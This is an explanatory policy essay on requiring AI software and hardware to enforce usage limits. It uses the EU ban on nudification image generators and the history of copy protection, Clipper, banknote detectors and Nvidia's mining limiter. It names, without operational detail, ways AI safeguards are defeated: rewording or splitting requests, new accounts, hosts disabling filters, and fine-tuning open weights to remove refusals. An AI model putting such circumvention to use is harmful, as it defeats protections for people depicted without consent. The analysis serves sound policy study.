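# Requiring AI Software and Hardware to Enforce Limits on How AI Is Used

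## What does it mean to require an AI system to enforce limits on its use?

Governments and AI developers set usage restrictions, which forbid some uses of AI systems that people may otherwise use freely. For example, a usage restriction might forbid people to make sexual images of real people with an image generator. A compliance requirement goes further and requires whoever builds the image generator to make it refuse such requests. This requirement can come from a statute or from a contract, such as a software licence. Film studios imposed comparable requirements on the makers of media players, to prevent copying, long before anyone proposed them for AI.

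The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the bloc's main AI law, the AI Act, contains both a usage restriction and a compliance requirement. The usage restriction prohibits anyone using an AI system outside purely private life from making realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Suppliers may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such images. The compliance requirement also prohibits them from offering a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without significant technical modification, if it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" against this. These rules took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*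 (2026).

Requiring an image model to refuse to make sexual images of real people is a good example of the enforcement problem, because few people dispute the rule but it is still hard to write software that applies it. A user types a description, perhaps attaches a photograph, and gets a picture back. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, made about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. The Center extrapolated this figure from a sample. X announced restrictions in January 2026.

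### Models, weights and hosts

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a picture. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. During training, software runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so programmers don't write rules for what the model should do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer ends up with a file of numbers, which anyone who has the file can copy.

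Running a finished model is called inference. It requires serving software, which loads the model's weights onto a chip, receives requests, runs the model and returns its answers. The chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. The host is whoever operates the machines and the serving software. Companies add other parts to a model to make a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A product can therefore refuse a request that the model inside it would have carried out.

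Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can use it to train the model to stop refusing.

Who has the weights depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model stays on the host's machines, and users reach it through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or by sending requests from their own programs. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The developer of a hosted model can change it for all users overnight, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or make them install an update.

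### Three ways to limit a use

A government that wants fewer sexual images of real people can forbid people to make them and punish those who do. Such a law places no requirements on the software. The punishment comes after the harm, and only if somebody finds the image and traces its maker. In TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the ban, says victims used to have to seek a remedy if they discovered an image, but "now we are stopping it at source."

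Governments and companies can also deny certain people access to the system, for example through export controls on chips or identity checks on cloud customers. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a lock that developers can build into the model itself. Without authorisation, a locked model trained to sort pictures into ten classes does no better than random guessing. The lock controls who can use the model but doesn't limit what authorised users do with it.

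Under a compliance requirement, the product refuses particular uses. For example, it gives a user a picture of a beach but refuses the same user's request for a naked picture of a neighbour. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the idea to hardware, with constraints in chips and firmware meant to make some behaviours "physically or cryptographically infeasible". Its example is training a model with more than a set amount of computing. That limit suits a chip because a chip can count calculations, but the count can't be used to tell the two picture requests apart.

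Some measures fall between denying access and refusing a use. For example, a chip that stops working when it leaves an approved country enforces a rule by itself, as under a compliance requirement, but the rule concerns who holds the chip rather than how it is used.

### Where a check can sit

A request for a picture passes through several layers of technology, and each layer handles a different part of the information. In the case of the image model:

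- The weights process the description and any attached photograph. They hold no record of who is asking or of what that person asked for yesterday. A developer can put a check here by training the model to refuse, or can leave pictures of naked people out of the training data so that the model draws them badly.
- The serving software handles the description, the photograph and the finished picture, and can also look up the user's account and earlier requests if the host keeps them. A filter at this layer can block a request before the model runs or discard the picture afterwards.
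- The driver, which passes work from the computer's operating system to the chip, and the firmware, which is the chip's own built-in control code, handle programs to run and blocks of memory to run them on. Nothing marks one of those blocks as a photograph of somebody.
- The chip carries out arithmetic on those blocks. It can measure how much work it does, and with the right circuits it can check a signature on the software it loads.
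- The cloud platform, if the host rents its machines, has the customer's name and payment details, the number of chips and how long they run. It does not normally read the requests, unless the cloud company operates the serving software as well.

Bengio and colleagues list hardware as one place where a deployer can monitor use, along with user interactions, inputs and outputs, and the model's internal computations. They say hardware monitoring can show which computations run and on whose behalf, but cannot catch every kind of threat.

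The measures the European Union suggests for image generators all belong to the upper layers. The preamble to the regulation mentions data cleaning and refusal training, which change the weights, and prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection, which fall to the serving software and the staff who run it. It proposes nothing for drivers, firmware or chips, which makes sense because little of the request reaches them.

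### What a compliance requirement needs

First, a machine has to be able to test the rule. The European ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. It excludes cartoons, medical simulations and edits that only change the background. Software can recognise nudity in a picture fairly well, but identifying the person is harder. An attached photograph or a celebrity's name in the description is a strong clue, but if a long description produces a private person's face, the host is unlikely to have a database that includes it. The picture also doesn't show whether the person consented, so under the regulation, suppliers of systems whose purpose is to make intimate images are expected to collect proof of consent before the picture is made.

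A supplier of a general image model will probably enforce a cruder rule than the legal one, such as "no nudity whenever the user attaches a photograph". This rule blocks some lawful pictures, including those of consenting adults, and allows some unlawful ones. The legal rule and the testable rule will differ in this way in any compliance requirement that depends on facts outside the machine.

The model itself might then do the testing, if it has been trained to refuse, or a second model might classify prompts and pictures. Either will make mistakes, and the European Union allows for this. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Bengio and colleagues call filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they take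 extra computing and that some attacks get past them.

Somebody other than the host also needs to be able to check that the component is still there and working. A regulator can test a hosted product from outside by sending it forbidden requests, although passing the test one day is weak evidence about the software running the next. Even this is impossible on machines that belong to strangers, so the evidence has to come from the machine itself, for example as a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running (remote attestation). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes this need from the previous one. It sorts twenty chip-level mechanisms by whether they detect what a chip is doing, prove that a claim about it is true, or constrain it. A filter constrains use but provides no proof that it is switched on.

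The last need is for non-compliant implementations, meaning software or hardware that does the same job without the check, to be scarce. If they are easy to get, the requirement mostly restrains people who would not have looked for them. Cost can keep non-compliant chips scarce, since very few companies can make advanced ones. Software costs nothing to copy, so its scarcity has to come from the law, secrecy or control over the places where people find it.

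In the image example, tools were plentiful before the ban. 444.hu cites a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and online harm, which identified 181 "nudify" sites and found that they drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month on average between December 2025 and March 2026. Many visitors presumably made no picture, but sites with that audience are easy to find. European authorities seem to have reached the same conclusion. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban began, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. Suppliers themselves face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

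### Who might want to defeat the check

The user is the most obvious person who might try to get around the limits. The user of a hosted image model can reword the description, split a request into innocent-looking steps or open a new account, but cannot change the software.

The host can switch off the filter, edit its settings, or swap in another model under the same name. It might do so to save on computing, to please customers who complain about false refusals, or because the forbidden use is its business.

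The maker, meaning whoever develops the model, writes the serving software or designs the chip, decides how good the check is. A maker who loses sales because of the check has reason to build a weak one and call it compliant. A compliance requirement usually puts the duty on the maker, so the law has to provide an incentive to build a good check, since the market doesn't.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of controlling models in use against each of these parties, with the developer as maker and the deployer as host. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped user and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a host at the same three levels, the figures are nine, two and none. Most of the controls rely on the host's cooperation and fail once the host can run the model on its own infrastructure. For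 the developer, three quarters of the ratings are "not applicable", because controls at the moment of use do not address what the developer did earlier. The ratings are one researcher's judgements and no one has measured them in the field, but the gap between user and host is large enough that changing a few disputed ratings would not remove it.

Ansari adds another party, the fine-tuner, who retrains the weights. Which limits the fine-tuner can undo depends on where they are enforced. Retraining can directly undo refusals trained into the weights. A check in the serving software stays in place unless the fine-tuner also controls that software, and a separate filter or an account suspension on the provider's platform stays in place unless the fine-tuner controls the platform.

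With a hosted image model, different people hold these roles, and the user who wants the forbidden picture controls none of the layers. Someone who downloads an open-weight image model onto a home computer is both user and host, and can become the fine-tuner too. That person can retrain the weights, replace the serving software and, with more effort, replace the driver, and is not subject to a cloud platform's rules. The firmware and the chip are much harder to change, but the request reaches them only as programs and blocks of numbers.

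## What happened when media players had to obey copy protection?

Long before AI image models existed, film studios faced the problem of the home computer, where one person controls almost every layer. Someone who buys a film on disc owns both the disc and the player, and the player has to unscramble the film to show it, so the owner already has everything needed to copy it. The studios wanted players that would show a film but not copy it. From the early 1990s, the studios, the record companies, the electronics industry and the US government tried several ways of making manufacturers build them, which led to many court rulings and published attacks.

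### Keys, licences and section 1201

The studio usually encrypts the film, and a player needs a secret number, called a key, to decrypt it. A licensing body gives keys only to manufacturers who sign its licence. The licence's compliance rules set out what the product may do with the decrypted film, such as which sockets it may send the picture to and whether it may record. Its robustness rules specify how hard the manufacturer must make it for an owner to extract the keys or tap the decrypted film. These rules often grade difficulty by the attacker's tools, so a product may have to resist someone with a screwdriver but not a professional laboratory.

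Encryption gives manufacturers a reason to sign the licence, because an otherwise working player can't play encrypted media without the keys. As long as the keys stay secret, non-compliant players stay scarce even without a law.

A contract binds only the people who sign it, and someone who extracts a key from a player and gives it away usually hasn't signed one. The US Congress covered those people in 1998 with section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the best-known anti-circumvention law. Section 1201 prohibits people from bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits them from supplying technology if its main purpose is to bypass such a measure, if it has little other commercial use, or if they market it for bypassing. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) that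 Congress wanted to fight piracy earlier, before anyone had copied the work.

Apart from one provision on video cassette recorders, the section does not require manufacturers to make their products respond to any particular protection measure. A company can generally sell a recorder that doesn't check for a "do not copy" mark on an unencrypted film, though selling a device for decrypting films without permission is illegal.

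### Digital tape recorders

Digital audio tape let people copy a compact disc, and then copy the copy, without losing any quality. In the first American mandate, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress required consumer digital audio recorders to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system used no encryption. It relied on a few extra bits sent with the music that show whether it is copyrighted and whether this version is an original. A compliant recorder copies an original, marks the copy as a copy, and refuses to record from anything that carries the mark. An owner could make any number of tapes from a disc but none from those tapes. Manufacturers and importers also paid the music industry a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media.

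Manufacturers built the check into consumer tape and MiniDisc recorders. But the Act applied only to machines made mainly for recording music, which excluded personal computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court decided that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. By then many people were copying music on computers with software that ignored the marks.

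### DVDs and DeCSS

The studios did not release films on DVD until they had stronger copy protection. Matsushita and Toshiba offered them the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996, and discs went on sale in early 1997. *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the Southern District of New York's trial ruling in the case the Second Circuit later heard, gives the best account of how CSS worked. A player combined keys stored on the disc with keys of its own to unscramble the film. Manufacturers paid only one million yen, then about $9,200, to license CSS for each category of product, and hundreds signed. The licence required them to keep the keys confidential and barred them from building digital outputs that could be used to copy a film.

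In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online took apart the code of a licensed software player for Windows. They found the algorithm and the keys, and wrote DeCSS, a small program that saves an unscrambled copy of a DVD film to the computer's hard drive. Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system for which no licensed player then existed. Within months hundreds of websites offered the program. The licence had obliged hundreds of companies to hide their keys, but one company hiding them badly was enough to defeat the protection.

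In principle, the studios could have made new discs that the exposed player's keys would not open. Within weeks, though, the programmer Frank Stevenson showed that the cipher was so weak that an ordinary computer could unlock a disc without any player's key. The remaining option was to replace the whole system, but more than five million American households already owned players that might not work with a new one. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who heard the studios' case, compared the release of DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination of a bank vault, but thought a bank could reset its lock far more cheaply than the studios could replace their system.

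The licensing body first sued in California under trade-secret law. On 29 December 1999, a judge refused to issue a temporary order against the people posting the code, according to Sound & Vision's *Judge Says "No" to DVD Copy Control Association*. The licensing body won an injunction the next month, but an appeals court reversed it in 2004 because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret.

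Section 1201 does not depend on secrecy, and it served the studios better. In January 2000 they sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine and had posted DeCSS on its website. Three of Kaplan's answers to the defence matter for any requirement backed by anti-circumvention law:

- The defence argued that CSS, with its short 40-bit key, was too weak to count as a measure that "effectively controls access". Kaplan held that a measure counts if controlling access is its function, however easily someone breaks it. Otherwise the statute would protect only the locks that nobody could pick.
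- The defence said DeCSS existed so that people could watch their own discs on Linux. Kaplan doubted that this was the only purpose, but he also held that it made no difference. The statute forbids supplying the tool, and the author's reasons matter only under a few narrow exceptions.
- The defence called an injunction futile, since DeCSS was all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this had troubled him. He answered that a court can stop a man from burning a pasture even if a wildfire is already on its way there, and that the opposite rule would reward defendants for getting others to join in.

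The Second Circuit upheld the injunction in November 2001. Johansen was outside its reach, and Norwegian courts acquitted him in 2003.

The trial record contains little evidence of actual copying. The studios' expert unscrambled *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, but then spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the compressed picture and another six hours trading the result for a copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger in a chat room. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. Kaplan still thought the threat was obvious because home connections were quickly getting faster, which they continued to do.

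Over the next decade the studios used section 1201 to keep DVD-copying software out of ordinary shops. In 2004 courts stopped the company 321 Studios from selling its popular copying program, and it closed that year. RealNetworks, which held a CSS licence, released a program that saved DVDs to a hard drive in encrypted form, and a court stopped that too in 2009. Anyone willing to search could still download a free program that copied DVDs.

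### HDCP and its shared arithmetic

Even if a player keeps its keys secret, someone could copy the film as it travels over the cable to the television. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts that link. Before sending its best picture, the player performs what *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, calls a handshake. The two devices check that they both hold keys from the licensing authority and agree on a shared secret number for encrypting the film. They must do this without having been connected before and without any help from the owner.

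The designers wanted the circuit to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they invented their own method instead of using standard public-key cryptography. Each device has a public list of 20 ones and 20 zeros and a private list of 40 large numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public lists. Each device then adds up its own private numbers at the positions where the other's public list has a one, and both get the same total.

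The totals match because the authority made every private list from a single secret table. A toy version with lists of two shows how. Suppose the table has rows (3, 5) and (5, 2):

- Device A has the public list (1, 0), so its private list is the first row, (3, 5).
- Device B has the public list (0, 1), so its private list is the second row, (5, 2).
- A takes its second number, because B's list has a one in second place, and gets 5. B takes its first number and also gets 5.
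- Device C has the public list (1, 1), so its private list is the sum of the two rows, (8, 7).

Anyone who opens up A and B can read both rows and work out C's private list without touching C. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) proved that the real scheme has the same property. Every device's private list is the same linear function of its public list, so the authority's secret fits in a table of 40 rows and 40 columns. A desktop computer can reconstruct that table in seconds from the private lists of 40 suitably different devices. A random set of 40 devices is suitable about 30% of the time, and a random set of 50 almost always contains a suitable 40.

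The HDCP licence let the authority blacklist a device whose keys had leaked, after which other devices would not communicate with it. But someone with the master key table can create new identities that are not on the blacklist, or build a device that copies the identity of whatever it is connected to. Crosby and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could buy keys instead of extracting them from devices, since the authority sold manufacturers 10,000 sets for $16,000. They recommended replacing the scheme with conventional cryptography, which they estimated would need fewer than 30,000 gates.

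The industry kept using HDCP after its flaws were published. Five years later, CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that they had changed Hollywood's plans. In September 2010, someone anonymously posted HDCP's master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. The cryptography blog post *Reposted* (2012) says this made things "much worse". From then on, anyone could design a device that every first-version HDCP product would accept as licensed.

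The leaked key did not cause a sudden flood of copied films, because using it at full video speed took special hardware and people who wanted copies already had easier ways of getting them from the discs. Small boxes that strip HDCP from the signal became easy to buy online. A second version of HDCP, which the licensing body had introduced in 2008, uses standard cryptography, and streaming services now generally require it for their highest-resolution video. The HDCP licence remained a binding contract after the leak, and television makers still needed it to sell sets that worked with other companies' players. Warner Bros. and the licensing body sued a company that sold converters that let films protected by the second version play on older equipment.

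### Researchers and the threat of a lawsuit

Outsiders are often best placed to find out whether a protection works, and section 1201 made some of them afraid to investigate. The clearest case began in September 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and technology companies, offered the public up to $10,000 for removing watermarks hidden in the sound of music. SDMI wanted portable players to check for these watermarks. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton reported that it had defeated all four watermarks on trial. The team gave up its claim to the money, which would have required it to keep its findings secret, and wrote a paper for a workshop in April 2001.

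Shortly before the workshop, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten that publishing the paper could expose his team to legal action under the DMCA, and the team withdrew it. The association then said it had never meant to sue. The researchers asked a court to rule that they could publish, and they presented the paper in August. A judge dismissed their case in November because they no longer faced a real threat of being sued. By then, SDMI had stopped work without agreeing on a technology.

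Legal risk also discouraged critics of HDCP. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told a conference in August 2001 that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks, but he would not publish the details for fear of a lawsuit or prosecution in the United States, according to IT World Canada (2001). Crosby and his co-authors did publish their analysis and thanked Intel for its comments, but Crosby added a personal statement that he did "not expect to analyze any more such schemes" while the DMCA remained unchanged.

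Section 1201 has an exception for encryption research, but it requires the researcher to make a good-faith effort to get permission first. The US Copyright Office has since recommended broader exemptions for security research. In 2024 it rejected an exemption for research on generative AI, mainly because it thought the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from companies' terms of service and not from section 1201. I expect a regulator who relies on outside testing of AI safeguards to run into problems with both section 1201 and terms of service.

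### AACS and revocation

The studios assumed that keys would leak when they designed the next disc system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). It arrived in 2006 with the two high-definition formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray, and used a strong, standard cipher. Its main novelty was a practical way to revoke, or shut out, compromised players. Every disc carries a block of data from which a player works out the disc's key. The licensing authority sorts players into a tree of overlapping groups, and each group shares a key. To revoke a player, the authority writes the block for new discs using only the keys of groups that exclude that player. All other players can still open an entry in the block. The revoked player can still play discs released before its revocation, because their blocks do not change.

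The first break came within a year, in December 2006, when someone using the name muslix64 released a program for copying HD DVDs. They had found the keys to individual films in the memory of a computer running a licensed software player. Two months later another hobbyist found a key that opened every disc then on sale and was short enough to fit on a T-shirt. The authority sent legal notices to websites that printed this key, and users responded by posting it on many more sites.

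In April 2007 the authority revoked the keys of the affected software players. The manufacturers issued updates, which customers had to install to play new films. The mechanism worked as intended, since honest owners could play films again after updating and the old key was useless on new discs. But about a week before the first of those discs went on sale, there were reports that someone had already extracted the new key from a preview copy.

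Revocation meant that a single break no longer defeated the protection permanently, so attackers had to extract a new key each time an old one was revoked. They tended to succeed because some licensed program always had to hold a working key on a machine that its owner controlled. SlySoft, a company in Antigua, relied on this to sell disc-copying software until 2016. A similar cycle seems likely for any AI developer who tries to lock model weights to approved machines.

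### Video recorders and the broadcast flag

The disc systems were all private arrangements backed by law. The US government has also tried twice to directly require manufacturers of video equipment to make their products obey copy protection, and succeeded once.

The successful case is section 1201(k) of the DMCA, which requires manufacturers of analogue video cassette recorders to make them respond to Macrovision's copy protection, as the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) notes. Macrovision added false pulses to a part of the video signal that never appears on screen. Televisions ignored the pulses, but they misled the circuit that adjusts a recorder's recording level, so the copy came out dim and unstable. A recorder with a better circuit could have defeated the protection by accident, but the law ruled this out from 2000. In return, Congress barred studios from using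 the protection to stop people from recording ordinary broadcasts, though they could use it on rented tapes and pay-per-view films.

Manufacturers complied without much trouble. The rule covered only one technology in videocassette recorders, which a handful of large companies made. Most recorders already behaved as the law required. People could buy a separate box that removed the copy protection from the signal, and Macrovision took legal action against the sellers under section 1201. Videocassettes were also becoming obsolete, so nobody can tell how well the rule would have worked over twenty years.

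The broadcast flag was far more ambitious. American television stations send their programmes over the air without encryption, so they had no keys to withhold and no licence for manufacturers to sign. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, considered requiring encryption but rejected it because the receivers people already owned would have stopped working. It chose a flag instead, a few bits in the digital signal that mean "do not redistribute". The flag could not itself prevent redistribution, so the scheme depended on a rule that receivers sold from 1 July 2005 must look for it.

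The rule was meant to stop people from sending programmes to everyone on the internet, but viewers could still record for themselves. A receiver could send flagged programmes to analogue outputs, and could send them to digital outputs or record them if it used approved protection. A computer could also send them to an unprotected digital output at reduced sharpness. Receivers had to treat an unchecked programme much like a flagged one, so manufacturers could not avoid the rule by leaving out the check.

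The film studios and five electronics companies asked for robustness rules strict enough to stop experts. The FCC thought this was more than the broadcast flag needed, since the studios described the flag as a limited measure that would work because most consumers would not hack their devices. The FCC required only that the protections "cannot be defeated or circumvented merely by an ordinary user" with generally available tools. The listed tools ranged from screwdrivers and soldering irons to debuggers and decompilers, which are programs for inspecting other programs.

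Even this modest standard is a problem for open-source software, because anyone can change the published code. An ordinary user may not be able to delete the flag check, but one volunteer can, and everyone else can then download the altered version. GNU Radio is free software that turns a computer and a general-purpose signal converter into a radio or television receiver. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in its *FNPRM Comments* that the robustness rule would probably make such projects unlawful in themselves if the FCC applied it to them. EFF also thought the rule as written did not reach them, because neither the computer nor the converter was designed to receive television. The FCC asked for further comments and left the question open.

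The FCC had no good way to handle open-source receivers. If it exempted them, anyone could lawfully use a non-compliant one, and if it covered them, it would have to ban software because users could modify it. Open-source programs for running AI models raise the same problem.

The FCC's broadcast flag rule never took effect. Libraries and consumer groups challenged it, and in May 2005 the D.C. Circuit unanimously struck it down in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, including equipment while it is receiving a broadcast, but the flag acted only after the broadcast was complete. The FCC had relied on its power to make rules that support its other duties, and the court found that the flag rules were "ancillary to nothing". When Congress had wanted television sets to have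 particular features, such as the ability to receive every channel, it had passed a statute, and a statute requiring the flag would have removed the court's objection. The court did not decide whether the flag was wise or whether it conflicted with copyright law.

Broadcasters said they would ask Congress for that, according to TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*, but Congress never enacted it, and the FCC deleted the invalidated rule in 2011. The episode offers a rare test of the industry's warnings. Viacom had threatened to end high-definition programming on CBS if there was no flag, according to Next TV's *Court Won’t Salute FCC’s Broadcast Flag*, but CBS stayed in high definition without one. Some stations that use a newer broadcasting standard have since begun to encrypt their signals, so receiver manufacturers need keys and a licence. The FCC had rejected encryption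 in 2003 mainly to protect existing receivers, but the new standard had none to protect.

### Leaked films and licensed players

Copy protection in media players failed to keep films off the internet. Once one person had unscrambled a film, the unprotected copy played on anything, so the restrictions built into millions of players did not affect anyone who downloaded it. In a 2002 paper on what they called the "darknet", Microsoft researchers argued that this would always happen. New releases still appear on piracy sites within days or hours.

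The FCC looked at the same facts in 2003 and called CSS an adequate "speed bump". In 2002, three years after DeCSS appeared, studios took a record $11.6 billion from DVD sales and rentals, more than cinemas took that year. This is good evidence that breaking CSS did not ruin the business, but weaker evidence that CSS helped, because DVD players were spreading quickly and sales would have grown anyway. By comparison, compact discs never had encryption. In 2009 Apple removed copy protection from the songs it sold, and download sales kept rising for several years.

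The stronger evidence that the licences worked is what manufacturers built. Large electronics companies did not sell DVD players with a copy button, although many customers would have liked one and it would have been easy to build. They also enforced region codes, which stop a disc bought on one continent from playing on another and have nothing to do with piracy. Companies with a brand, a factory and money to lose followed the rules for decades, even after the keys were public, because they could not risk losing the licence or a lawsuit.

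Some of the burden fell on people who were not pirates. Linux users could not lawfully watch discs they had paid for until someone bought a licence for them. In the broadcast flag case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the rule would probably have stopped librarians at North Carolina State University from putting short television clips online for a Spanish course, a use the FCC agreed was lawful.

Streaming services still use the same combination of encryption, licensed players and section 1201. Google, Microsoft and Apple supply the protection software, and services commonly send their highest-quality video only to devices that handle the keys in shielded hardware. Copies still leak, but a streaming service has an account for each viewer and issues keys every time someone presses play, so it can cut off a compromised device the same day, even from films it released years ago. DVD makers could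 not revoke access to a disc after selling it, and developers of open-weight models likewise cannot revoke access to a model after people have downloaded it.

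## How have requirements to block a use fared in other products?

Copy protection relied on secret keys, licences and section 1201. Most other attempts to make a product block a use have had much less support. The US government tried it with a chip for telephones, central banks with photocopiers, Nvidia with graphics cards and the drone maker DJI with its own aircraft. New York is now trying it with 3D printers. Only New York's attempt is a compliance requirement in the full sense, because a statute orders manufacturers to build in the check, and it won't bind them until about 2029. The other four were voluntary, so they are better evidence of whether such blocks work technically than of how a legal mandate would fare.

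### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had designed it. The chip was meant to give businesses strong encryption while preventing conversations that police with a warrant could not decrypt.

Every chip had its own secret key, and two government offices each kept half of it. The two telephones agreed on a new key for each call. The sending chip then transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key, plus the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip used the checksum to test whether the block was genuine, and would not decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, collect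 the two halves of that chip's key and recover the key to the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the 16-bit checksum. It has only 65,536 possible values, so a block of random bits passes the test about once in every 65,536 tries. Blaze's equipment could test about 26 blocks a second, so finding a working forgery took 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip then decrypted the call as usual, but the police would find nothing useful in the block. The NSA replied that few callers would wait that long, which was a fair point about telephone calls but less so about stored files or email.

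By then Clipper was already short of customers. Its access field did nothing for buyers, nobody had to buy it, and anyone could make or use encryption without it. The program PGP had been free to download since 1991, and foreign companies sold encryption products with no American access built in. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80% of respondents opposed the plan. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper telephones to get the market started, but few private customers followed, and by 1996 the government had moved on to other proposals. Blaze's finding embarrassed the programme, but the lack of buyers would probably have ended it anyway.

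### Banknotes in copiers and image editors

Central banks had more success with photocopiers. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a Xerox colour copier would not copy euro notes. He traced this to a pattern of five small circles scattered over the notes, which he named the EURion constellation. The pattern now appears on dozens of currencies. To recognise a banknote, a copier only has to detect five circles at the right distances from one another.

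Image editors use a different detector. A group of central banks developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System and offered it to software companies as a sealed module. Adobe put it into Photoshop in 2003 without having seen its inner workings, and customers found out when the program refused to open their pictures of banknotes. Steven Murdoch, another Cambridge researcher, showed in 2004 that the module did not depend on the five circles. It appears to look for a hidden watermark.

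The scheme for blocking copies of banknotes is voluntary. Only a small number of companies make colour copiers, and hardly any of their customers have a lawful reason to want a perfect copy of a banknote, so the companies had little to lose by joining. The check is easy to avoid. Photoshop users soon found that older versions and other programs would open the same files, and GIMP, a free image editor whose code anyone can change, never had the check.

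Banknote detection, which supporters of mandates for other products often cite as a success, has not stopped people from counterfeiting with ordinary printers. According to the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, inkjet and laser printers produced about 60% of the $88.7 million in fake currency recovered in the country in 2013, up from less than 1% in 1995. A hair stylist in Richmond, Virginia, admitted bleaching five-dollar notes and printing larger ones on the paper with a home printer. The detectors may well have stopped office workers from copying notes for fun, and counterfeiting might have grown faster without them, but nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

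### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners were buying them. The Ethereum network paid people whose computers solved numerical puzzles, and gaming cards solved them quickly. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 mid-range and high-end cards in the first three months of the year, a quarter of the total. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would mine Ethereum at half speed. Miners could instead buy a separate line of Nvidia chips with no video output.

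Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining is the closest precedent for a limit on AI chips, because the graphics card itself had to recognise a kind of work. The work sent to a card isn't labelled "Ethereum", but the Ethereum puzzle used memory in an unusual way. For each guess, the card made 64 small reads from unpredictable places in a table of more than four gigabytes, with little arithmetic in between, and it kept doing this for hours. Games don't behave like that. Nvidia never published its test, but owners reported that a card started mining at full speed and then slowed down, which suggests that the test was based on the work itself and not on the program's name.

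Miners could not disguise the pattern by switching to another puzzle, because the network would have rejected their answers. Few of the workloads that anyone might want to restrict are this hard to change.

Nvidia split the limiter between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip, and a spokesman said "a secure handshake" among them would prevent its removal. Within a few weeks, Nvidia posted a test driver that accidentally left the limiter out for some RTX 3060 set-ups. It soon withdrew the file, but people had already copied it. Nvidia made later RTX 3060 cards require a newer driver, and from May it put the limiter in new versions of three more models. It said that over 80% of the newest desktop gaming cards it shipped in the quarter that ended in August had the limiter.

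Mining software developers then attacked the limiter directly. In August 2021 the program NBMiner reached about 70% of full speed. Other programs mined Ethereum just below the level that triggered the limiter and used the rest of the card's capacity to mine a second currency. In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the limiter from every card. In May NiceHash, a mining marketplace, and NBMiner both released versions that mined at full speed, about fifteen months after the RTX 3060 went on sale. Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia's drivers stopped applying the limit that autumn.

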